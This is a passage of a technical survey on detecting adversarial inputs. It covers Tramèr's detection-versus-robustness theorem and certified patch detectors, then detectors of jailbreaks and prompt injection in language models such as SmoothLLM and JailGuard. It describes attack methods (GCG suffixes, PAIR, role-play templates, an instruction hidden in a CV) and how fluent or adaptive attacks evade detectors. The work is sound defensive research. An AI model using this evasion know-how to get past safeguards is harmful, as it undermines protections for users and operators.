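In the theorem, a detector is a classifier that can reject an input instead of labelling it. It is robust on a natural image $x$ if it labels $x$ correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every image within $\epsilon$ of $x$. Rejecting $x$ itself counts as a failure, so a detector can't succeed by rejecting everything. A classifier that can't reject is robust on $x$ only if it correctly labels every image within its distance limit.

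Suppose a detector is not robust within $\epsilon$ on a share $\beta$ of natural images. By the theorem, we can then build a classifier that is not robust within $\epsilon/2$ on at most the same share. On unaltered images, the classifier makes no more errors than the detector, if we count the detector's rejections as errors.

The classifier takes an input $\hat x$, which an attacker may have altered. If the detector accepts $\hat x$, the classifier returns the detector's label. Otherwise it searches all images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that the detector accepts, and returns that image's label. If it finds none, it guesses.

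Suppose the detector is robust on an image $x$, and the attacker moves $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$ to $\hat x$.

1. The search always finds an accepted image, because $x$ itself is within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ and the detector accepts $x$.
2. The image it finds, $x'$, may not be $x$, but it can't be far away. The attacker moved at most $\epsilon/2$ from $x$ and the search goes at most $\epsilon/2$ further, so $x'$ is within $\epsilon$ of $x$.
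3. The detector is robust within $\epsilon$ of $x$, so if it accepts $x'$, it gives $x'$ the correct label.

The classifier can therefore fail only on images where the detector is not robust. If a detector is robust on 7,500 of 10,000 test images, the classifier withstands every attack of half the size on at least those 7,500.

A simple example shows why the distance halves. Suppose each input is a single number, with a natural cat at 0 and a natural dog at 5. The detector answers "cat" up to 0.5 and "dog" from 4.5, and rejects everything in between. It is robust to changes of up to 4, so the classifier should withstand changes of up to 2.

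If the attacker moves the cat to 2, the detector rejects it and the search covers 0 to 4. The only accepted points in that range are labelled "cat", so the answer is right. If the attacker moves the cat to 3, the detector still rejects it, but the search covers 1 to 5, where the only accepted points are labelled "dog", so the answer is wrong. Detection only requires recognising that 3 is not a normal input, while correct classification also requires identifying which input it came from.

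Error-correcting codes have the same property. If a sender repeats each bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. A receiver can detect two flipped bits but correct only one, because two flips turn 000 into 011, which is closer to 111.

### From a robust classifier to a detector

Conversely, given a classifier that is robust within $\epsilon/2$, we can build a detector that is robust within $\epsilon$. The detector rejects an input if the classifier gives a different label to any image within $\epsilon/2$ of it, and otherwise returns the classifier's label for the input. On the line, a classifier that switches from "cat" to "dog" at 2.5, with a search distance of 2, gives the detector we started with.

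For the proof, suppose that an attacker moves $x$ by up to $\epsilon$ and the classifier mislabels the result. The point halfway between the two images is within $\epsilon/2$ of both. The classifier is robust on $x$, so it labels the halfway point correctly. The altered image therefore has a differently labelled neighbour within $\epsilon/2$, and the detector rejects it. (Tramèr states the result for any metric, but this step needs a halfway point, which doesn't always exist. Under $L_0$, for example, nothing lies halfway between two images that differ in one pixel.)

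Building a detector from a robust classifier in this way lowers accuracy on normal images. A detector built from the CIFAR-10 network by Bartoldson and colleagues would cover changes of up to 16/255. But it would correctly label only about 74% of unaltered images, the network's accuracy under attacks of up to 8/255, and would reject most of the others.

The A²D detector similarly flags inputs whose labels are easy to change. But the construction needs a classifier that is already robust. For nearly every natural image, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network gives a different label to some image within 8/255 of it, so a detector built from that network would reject almost everything.

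### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not show that robust detection is impossible. People can usually label slightly altered images correctly, so robust classifiers can presumably exist, and therefore robust detectors can too.

It also allows for fast detectors where no equally fast classifier exists. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and trying just two settings for each would take $2^{3072}$ runs of the detector, or about $10^{925}$. A gradient-based search would be much faster but might miss the images the detector accepts.

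Tramèr doubts that this loophole helps much, because current classifiers seem to be limited by data rather than computing power. Adversarial training can already produce a network that labels every CIFAR-10 training image correctly under attack, but such networks do much worse on new images. The slow classifier uses the trained detector unchanged, so all of its extra computation comes after training.

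In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) prove that a defence that does extra computation after seeing the input can be strictly stronger than any defence that publishes a fixed model. The proof relies on several cryptographic assumptions and doesn't establish whether the same is true for photographs.

*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025), an earlier version of that work, compares detection with mitigation, which means giving an acceptable answer despite the attack. The two are equivalent for classification. But for one generative task with many acceptable outputs, mitigation is possible and detection is not, again under cryptographic assumptions.

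The theorem also applies only to detectors that evaluate one input at a time and withstand every change within $\epsilon$. It doesn't cover detectors that only stop attackers who are unaware of them, or stateful detectors, whose output depends on earlier queries.

Some known limits on classifiers carry over to detectors. If every classifier with a given accuracy on normal images must fail on a share $\beta$ of images under changes of up to $\epsilon$, then every detector with that accuracy must fail on the same share under changes of up to $2\epsilon$. (Tramèr's text gives $\epsilon/2$ here, but the proof supports only $2\epsilon$.) Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) conclude in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* that, for problems with two classes, rejecting inputs improves robustness only by worsening performance on normal inputs, no matter how the designer chooses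 which inputs to reject.

Rejecting inputs can help much more against a different kind of attacker. *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020) considers one who can move an input's internal features any distance, but only in a limited set of randomly chosen directions. With no limit on distance, robust classification becomes very hard. But the attacker probably can't get close to a training example of another class, so a classifier that abstains when no training example is nearby can be provably robust.

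### Checking published claims

The theorem gives a quick test of whether a detector's reported results are plausible. We can compare the detector's claimed accuracy against changes of a certain size with the best known classifier's accuracy against changes half that size. Classifiers have been tested much more thoroughly, so if the detector's results imply a classifier far better than the best known one, this suggests that the detector's evaluation was too weak.

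Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors. Where their designers had reported only separate error rates, he used a cautious estimate:

$$\text{accuracy with detection} \;\geq\; 1 - \text{false alarm rate} - \text{miss rate} - \text{classification error}$$

For example, Raghuram and colleagues reported in 2021 that their CIFAR-10 detector had a false alarm rate of 20%, a miss rate of at most 19% and a classification error of 5% under informed attacks within an $L_2$ distance of 4. Its accuracy with detection is therefore at least 100 − 20 − 19 − 5 = 56%. By the theorem, this implies that a classifier exists with 56% accuracy under attacks within a distance of 2. The best classifier Tramèr knew of had 10% accuracy at that distance. On MNIST, Raghuram and colleagues allowed attacks within a distance of 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of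 a different digit, so an attacker could often just replace the image with another digit.

The table shows this result and six others, mostly for detectors from earlier sections.

| Detector | Dataset | Change allowed | Claimed accuracy with detection | Best classifier at half the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST | $L_2$, 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | $L_2$, 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
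| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | $L_2$, 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| NIC | CIFAR-10 | $L_\infty$, 4/255 | 96% | 85% |
| *The Odds are Odd* | CIFAR-10 | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 | $L_\infty$, 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | $L_2$, 1.0 | 67% | 54% |

For 12 of the 14 detectors, at least one claim implied that a classifier more robust than any then known could exist. Most of their designers had tested them only against fixed attacks, which gave little evidence of how well the detectors would handle attacks designed to evade them.

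Classifiers have improved since, but not enough to make all these claims plausible. The Mahalanobis result implies a classifier with 81% accuracy against perturbations within 10/255. The highest accuracy that Bunzel lists for CIFAR-10 in July 2026 is 75.28% within 8/255, and raising the limit to 10/255 can only lower it.

NIC's CIFAR-10 result implies a classifier with 96% accuracy under attacks within 2/255. None of the 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks in Bunzel's comparison labels more than about 95.2% of images correctly, even without an attack. Tramèr's 96% figure may be too high, though, because NIC's false alarm rate of about 4% leaves no room for classification errors. NIC's ImageNet result implies 68% accuracy within 1/255, while the best classifier of the time had 55%. An accuracy of 68% is probably achievable now, since the best network in Bunzel's comparison has about 64% even within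 the larger bound of 4/255.

A detector can pass this check and still be easy to evade. The result from *The Odds are Odd* looked plausible because it was lower than the best classifier's, but an adaptive attack had already reduced the detection rate to zero.

The mutation detector also passes this check, by our own rough calculation. With activation inverse on MNIST, it had a false alarm rate of 10.3%, a miss rate of 3.6% and a classification error of 1.7%, which gives 84.4% accuracy with detection. FGSM changed each pixel by 0.35, so the implied classifier would have 84% accuracy within half that distance, 0.175. An adversarially trained MNIST classifier in Tramèr's comparison has 94% accuracy within 0.25. This makes the mutation result unsurprising, but it comes only from attacks that were not designed to evade the detector.

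### Classifiers with a certified option to abstain

Some detectors come with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can evade them on a given image. The simplest approach uses a robustness certificate, a proof that a classifier gives the same label to everything within $\epsilon$ of an input. An adversarial input within $\epsilon$ of a correctly labelled image can't have such a certificate, because the classifier gives the original image a different label. A detector that rejects every input without a certificate therefore catches all such attacks. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) takes this approach and notes that it may also flag some normal inputs.

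The distance that the certificate covers determines the trade-off between the detector's two kinds of error. *Playing it Safe* (2019) analyses a classifier that abstains within a distance $\gamma$ of its decision boundary. Let $m$ be a natural image's distance from the boundary, negative if the classifier mislabels the image. The classifier fails on the unaltered image if $m \leq \gamma$, because it either abstains or gives the wrong label. An attacker has to move the image by $m$ to reach the boundary and by another $\gamma$ to leave the abstention zone, so an attack within $\epsilon$ can succeed only if $m < \epsilon - \gamma$. A larger $\gamma$ therefore stops more attacks but rejects more normal images. With $\gamma = \epsilon/2$, both kinds of failure require a margin of no more than $\epsilon/2$, which is the same halving as in Tramèr's theorem.

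Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter, in *Provably robust classification of adversarial examples with detection*, instead add an "abstain" class to the network and train it together with the other classes. To prove that an image is safe, they use interval bound propagation, which calculates the lowest and highest values each neuron could take under any permitted change.

The neuron from the mutation example has incoming values (2, 1, 1), weights (0.8, −0.5, 0.3) and an output of 1.4. If an attacker can change each incoming value by up to 0.1, the output can move by at most 0.1 × (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.3) = 0.16, so it stays between 1.24 and 1.56. The next layer uses these ranges as its inputs, and so on up to the logits. The method treats each range as independent of the others, so the bounds become looser with every layer. It may therefore fail to prove that a safe image is safe, but it never certifies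 an unsafe one.

With $y$ as the correct class and $a$ as the abstain class, the proof has to show that for every wrong class $k$ and every permitted change,

$$\max(Z_y - Z_k,\; Z_a - Z_k) \geq 0$$

So for each alteration of a cat image, either "cat" or "abstain" must score at least as high as "dog", but it doesn't have to be the same one each time. One alteration might give logits of 5 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 1 for "abstain", and another might give 3, 4 and 6.

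The certified networks are much less accurate than ordinary ones. The table shows results for CIFAR-10, where an ordinarily trained network labels about 95% of unaltered images correctly.

| Change covered | Accuracy on unaltered images | Provable accuracy with detection |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 44.4% | At least 36.4% |
| 16/255 | 33.6% | At least 32.1% |

Tramèr compared these results with a certified classifier that Zhang and colleagues published in 2020. The classifier's provable accuracy was 39% for changes of up to 4/255 and 33% for changes of up to 8/255. The detector therefore handled changes about twice as large at nearly the same accuracy, as the theorem would suggest. The comparison is less informative than it would be for uncertified defences, because with enough computing time one could certify any robust classifier by checking every permitted change.

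*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami et al., 2022) uses several abstain classes. In principle, an extra layer that merged them into one would give the same results, but it would loosen the bounds. Simply adding classes didn't work well, because several ended up catching the same kinds of adversarial input, and on CIFAR-10 the network did worse with ten abstain classes than with one. With a training penalty for unused classes, provable accuracy was more than 5% higher than with a single abstain class.

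Their MNIST results show a more favourable trade-off, though they come from a PGD attack rather than a proof. With changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, PGD succeeded on 11.35% of images against ordinary adversarial training and on 3.91% against the network with several abstain classes. The error rate on unaltered images rose from 2.91% to 4.97%. A single abstain class did almost as well, with PGD succeeding on 4.15% of images and an error rate of 4.74% on unaltered ones.

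### Certified detection of patches

Proofs are more practical against patch attacks, such as a sticker on a traffic sign, where the attacker can change pixels without limit but only in one small region. In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) found that simple attacks designed with knowledge of the defence broke most existing methods that tried to clean up the image before classifying it. They also proposed the first certified defence against patches.

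Tramèr's theorem doesn't apply to patches. Its proof adds two distances, but two patches of the same size in opposite corners don't form one patch of twice the size.

Most certified patch detectors make copies of the image, each with a different part masked. The masks are large enough and close enough together that any possible patch falls completely under at least one. The detector raises an alarm if any copy's label differs from the unmasked image's label.

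Suppose every masked copy of a clean image gets the correct label. Wherever an attacker puts the patch, one mask hides it completely, so the copy made with that mask is the same as for the clean image and still gets the correct label. If the patch makes the network mislabel the unmasked image, the two labels differ and the detector raises an alarm. The proof works for any network and any patch content.

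Researchers define certified detection in two ways. *CrossCert* (2024) requires an alarm whenever the patch makes the network label an image differently from the clean version. This definition doesn't help if the clean image was already mislabelled, because the attacker can keep the wrong label and use the patch to prevent an alarm. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) requires an alarm whenever the network mislabels the patched image.

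Their detector, HiCert, can also certify an image when the model mislabels some of its masked copies. It raises an alarm if a masked copy gets a different label from the unmasked image, or the same label with confidence below a threshold. It certifies a clean image if every mislabelled copy has confidence below that threshold. After an attack, the copy that hides the patch gets either a different label from the patched image or the same label with low confidence, so the detector raises an alarm.

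*PatchGuard++ (2021)* instead ignores disagreements from low-confidence copies, which reduces false alarms but means it can certify fewer images. The table compares the three methods on ImageNet with a patch of 32 × 32 pixels, about 2% of the image. The network labels 82.5% of unaltered images correctly. The "certified" columns give the percentage of all images that are both certified and correctly labelled, while the false alarm rate is a percentage of the correctly labelled images.

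| Method | Confidence threshold | Certified | False alarms | Certified with no false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard++ | 0.8 | 42.4% | 0.7% | 42.4% |
| PatchGuard++ | 0.5 | 61.4% | 5.6% | 61.4% |
| Masking agreement | None | 69.3% | 16.0% | 69.3% |
| HiCert | 0.5 | 77.9% | 25.6% | 61.4% |
| HiCert | 0.8 | 82.0% | 48.6% | 42.4% |
| HiCert | 0.9 | 82.4% | 83.4% | 13.7% |

At a threshold of 0.8, HiCert certifies nearly every image that the network labels correctly, but it also flags almost half of them when there is no attack. Under Tramèr's definition, which counts rejecting a normal image as a failure, HiCert's accuracy is 42.4%, compared with 69.3% for simple masking agreement. Zhou and colleagues argue that safety can matter more than convenience in critical systems. With HiCert, the share of images that the network labels correctly but the detector can't protect falls from 13.2%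 to 0.5%. That may be worth the false alarms if a person or another system can check them.

In these tests, an actual attack with a 32 × 32 patch got past masking agreement on almost all the ImageNet images that the method couldn't certify. The guarantee also covers only a single patch of at most the stated size, not a larger patch or a slight change to every pixel.

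## Detecting attacks on language models by mutating the prompt

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a harmful answer anyway. In a hijacking attack, also called prompt injection, the attacker hides an instruction in material the model has to process. For example, a line hidden in a CV might make a recruitment program answer "Hire him". Researchers have tried to detect both kinds of attack much as they detect adversarial images, by altering the input and checking whether the output changes.

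### How prompt attacks differ from image attacks

An adversarial image has to stay close to a natural one. A jailbreak doesn't have to stay close to anything. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, describe the attacker's task as finding a prompt $P$ for which

$$\mathrm{JB}(\mathrm{LLM}(P)) = 1$$

where $\mathrm{LLM}(P)$ is the model's response and $\mathrm{JB}$ equals 1 if that response is objectionable. The condition contains no distance, and there is no obvious one to add. Inserting "not" adds three letters and can reverse a request, while a translation changes every word and keeps the meaning. Without an agreed distance, nobody can state a budget within which a detector should work. Tramèr's theorem, which relates robustness at one distance to robustness at half that distance, doesn't apply either.

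It is also harder to tell whether an attack has succeeded, because someone has to judge whether a paragraph is harmful, whereas a classifier's label is either right or wrong. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) manually checked 40 responses that an automated judge had counted as harmful and found that only 3 met a stricter standard of actionable harm. Responses also vary without any attack, because language models usually choose their words partly at random.

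Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) is the jailbreak most similar to an image attack. It uses the model's gradients to build a string of characters, usually gibberish, that makes the model comply with a harmful request when the string is added to it. Other jailbreaks use fluent text. People write role-play stories around a request, and in an attack called PAIR, a second language model keeps rewriting the request until it works.

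### Perplexity filters

The simplest detectors look for the gibberish. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. For a text of $n$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$ it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely tokens. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) describes two filters. One rejects a prompt if its overall perplexity is above a threshold, and the other checks short windows of the prompt separately.

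Suppose a prompt has 80 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 20, followed by a 20-token suffix with a perplexity of 5,000. The perplexity of the whole prompt is only about 60, because the ordinary tokens lower the average. A ten-token window inside the suffix would still have a perplexity of about 5,000.

These filters work against GCG and little else. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a review of jailbreak defences, describes them as limited to attacks with unreadable suffixes. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports the same limitation in Google's test of a filter on Gemini 1.5 against instructions hidden in emails. The filter worked extremely well against an automated search that produced unreadable text, but poorly against an attack that produced readable text. A well-written story, for example, contains no improbable stretch for the filter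 to detect. The filter adds little computation, though, because a model can calculate these probabilities while it processes the prompt.

### SmoothLLM and the majority vote

SmoothLLM relies on GCG suffixes being fragile. Robey and colleagues found that randomly changing a tenth of a suffix's characters could reduce the attack's success rate to below 1%. Their defence makes $N$ copies of the prompt and alters a share $q$ of the characters in each. It can insert random characters, swap existing characters for random ones, or overwrite one continuous stretch. The model answers every copy, and a judge decides which answers are jailbreaks. SmoothLLM returns one of the jailbroken answers if they make up more than half of the total, and one of the harmless answers otherwise.

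If each altered copy defeats the attack independently with probability $\alpha$, the vote defeats it with probability

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

With ten copies and $\alpha = 0.8$, this is 99.4%. With $\alpha = 0.3$, it is 15%, which is worse than using a single altered copy. The vote therefore helps only against attacks that most alterations defeat.

The weak part of a GCG attack is its suffix. In the experiments on Llama 2, the average attack prompt had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Altering 10% of the prompt changes about 16 characters, about nine of them in the suffix. If the attack fails once five suffix characters have changed, nearly every mutated copy defeats it. A fluent jailbreak has no such weak part, because a model can usually interpret a sentence with a few typing errors.

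The results fit this explanation. On Vicuna, an open model, GCG succeeded 98% of the time without a defence and less than 1% against SmoothLLM with swaps and more than six copies. SmoothLLM only halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, although it reduced the rate by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5. Across four models, SmoothLLM cut PAIR's success by 60%, compared with 32% for a perplexity filter.

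Changing characters also makes ordinary answers worse. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. Robey and colleagues suggest returning the answer to the original prompt unless every altered copy produces a jailbreak. As printed, this rule would return the harmful answer to a GCG prompt even if none of its altered copies produced a jailbreak, so the program presumably works differently. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaces the character changes with alterations that keep the prompt's meaning.

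The simplest judge searches for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry". A guard model (a language model trained to recognise unsafe text) works better but takes about ten model runs per prompt, according to *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025). Neither judge helps much against hijacking. For example, if a hidden instruction makes a spam filter answer "not spam", the answer contains no harmful text or refusal for the judge to detect.

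### How JailGuard compares responses

*JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by comparing the responses with one another. It is designed to detect both jailbreaks and hijacking, in text and in images. It is the closest counterpart to the mutation detector, but it changes the input instead of the model.

1. It makes eight variants of the prompt or image, and the model responds to each.
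2. It turns each response into a list of numbers by averaging standard word vectors, which are similar for words with similar meanings.
3. It calculates the cosine similarity $S_{i,k}$ between every pair of responses, then scales each row of similarities to add up to one: $Q_i(k) = S_{i,k}/\sum_j S_{i,j}$.
4. It compares every two rows using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if they are identical:

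$$D_{i,j} = \sum_{k=1}^{8} Q_i(k)\log\frac{Q_i(k)}{Q_j(k)}$$

5. It raises an alarm if any divergence reaches 0.02 for text or 0.025 for images. It also raises one if all eight responses contain a refusal phrase, since they would then be too similar to trigger the first rule.

Suppose seven variants of a jailbreak get the same harmful answer in slightly different words, with a similarity of 0.95 between any two answers. The eighth gets a refusal, with a similarity of 0.5 to the rest. By our arithmetic, the divergence between two harmful answers is about 0.0004, while that between a harmful answer and the refusal is 0.086, four times the threshold. One refusal is therefore enough for JailGuard to raise an alarm, while SmoothLLM would need at least four in eight. But if all eight variants succeed, the responses are similar and JailGuard misses the attack.

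Eight operators mutate text. Three replace, insert or delete characters at random, and a fourth adds punctuation. Another swaps words for synonyms, and a sixth translates the prompt into a random language and back. The last two, targeted replacement and targeted insertion, find the three sentences with the most frequently repeated words and alter them five times as heavily as the rest. Long role-play jailbreaks tend to be repetitive. In one well-known template, the character's name, AIM, appears 19 times, so the sentences about AIM receive the most changes.

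By default, JailGuard chooses an operator at random for each text variant, using targeted insertion 52% of the time and punctuation and translation 24% each. It has ten operators for images, similar to the alterations used in earlier image detectors. The default ones are blurring, rotating and reducing the number of shades.

### What JailGuard detected

Zhang and colleagues tested it on GPT-3.5 Turbo with 2,000 jailbreaks, 2,000 hijacking prompts and 6,000 ordinary prompts. They kept only attacks that had worked on the model. This excluded many, including 298 of the 300 prompts from DeepInception, an attack that nests a request inside several fictional scenes. The table compares several detectors on this data. We calculated some of the false alarm rates from the published precision and detection rates.

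| Detector | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| JailGuard, default mix | 86.1% | 13.8% |
| JailGuard, targeted insertion only | 79.2% | 11.6% |
| JailGuard, translation only | 83.4% | 20.7% |
| SmoothLLM, swaps | 45.0% | 6.1% |
| GPT-3.5, asked to identify attacks | 87.8% | 37.6% |
| Perplexity filter with windows | 99.4% | 94.2% |

The perplexity result mainly shows that the threshold was far too low. SmoothLLM's low detection rate comes largely from its search for refusals. When Zhang and colleagues applied the same kind of vote to JailGuard's own variants, the detection rate fell from 86.1% to 41.8%. Comparing the responses therefore matters more than the choice of operators.

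The image test of JailGuard used 400 attacks and 600 ordinary inputs on MiniGPT-4, a model that accepts pictures and text. JailGuard detected 88.3% of the attacks, with about 20.7% false alarms.

These figures are probably optimistic, because Zhang and colleagues chose the thresholds and the mix of operators using 70% of the data on which they then reported results. Attacks are also far rarer in real use than in their data, which has two attacks for every three ordinary prompts, although they describe this ratio as a simulation of real use. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, only about 0.6% of JailGuard's alarms on text would be correct.

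Many false alarms come from open-ended requests. Someone who asks for names for a Telegram group will get different suggestions each time, and JailGuard can treat that variety as a sign of attack. Using more variants of the prompt makes false alarms more likely, because a single unusual response triggers an alarm. In a smaller test, 32 variants caught every attack, but overall accuracy was highest with 6 to 14 variants for most mutation operators.

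The missed attacks include fluent prompts that the model doesn't recognise as harmful. In one, a user claiming to be a novelist asks how a character could carry valuables across a border without arousing suspicion. The model tends to answer this like any other question about a story, so altering a few words makes no difference.

Checking a prompt takes eight extra model calls and about 3,600 to 4,000 tokens, which cost roughly one cent at GPT-3.5 prices. Running the calls together takes one to two seconds. On MiniGPT-4, the eight variants needed 3.95 GB of extra memory, a quarter of what the model used.

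### Tests by other researchers

JailGuard did much worse in later tests on models that accept images. In *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025), it detected 86.0% of attacks on LLaVA with 35.3% false alarms, and 64.1% of attacks on Qwen2.5-VL with 51.9% false alarms. Its AUROC on Qwen2.5-VL was 0.44, worse than guessing. *JailDAM* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.48 for JailGuard on a version of MiniGPT-4, though 0.80 on one of the three sets of attacks. Both papers present rival detectors, and better settings might have helped JailGuard, since Zhang and colleagues recommend retuning it for each model.

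The tests on Qwen2.5-VL also showed why the method failed. The model refused nearly every variant of some attacks and gave a harmful answer to every variant of others. In both cases the responses agreed, so the divergence stayed low. Missing an attack that the model refuses anyway does no harm, so the scores are somewhat unfair to JailGuard, but the misses on attacks that work every time are real failures. Rotating the image caused many of the false alarms because it changed the model's answers to innocent questions about photographs.

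Detectors that use the model's internal activations generally did better. In the same tests, one based on Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of about 0.98 on both models and added at most 5.5% to the time of one LLaVA run, but it flagged 15% to 25% of ordinary inputs. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) likewise found higher average AUROCs for detectors that use internal information than for JailGuard and others that don't. *Beyond AUROC* recommends judging deployed detectors at a false alarm rate of 1%. At that rate, most of the existing detectors in *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) caught very few attacks, and those that used only inputs and outputs often caught none.

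### Detectors in use

We found no report of JailGuard or SmoothLLM protecting a commercial service. Most of the systems that developers describe using are trained classifiers, which detect harmful content rather than responses that change when the prompt is mutated. They don't need to run the main model several times, and they can raise far fewer false alarms. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports false-alarm rates of 0.1% for Llama Guard 4, 0.6% for PromptGuard and 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation tool, though on different prompts from those used to test JailGuard.

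A detector with a low false alarm rate can still miss many attacks. *DecipherGuard* (2025) found that the detection rates of Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation tool fell by 24% to 37% when jailbreaks disguised the unsafe requests. An October 2025 study found that published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection were much weaker against adaptive attacks than their designers had reported.

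*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that combines trained classifiers with probes, small detectors that read the model's internal activations. Anthropic monitors the classifiers on real traffic. It has also had outsiders try to break the system: human testers recruited with the security company HackerOne, the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, and the research organisation FAR.AI.
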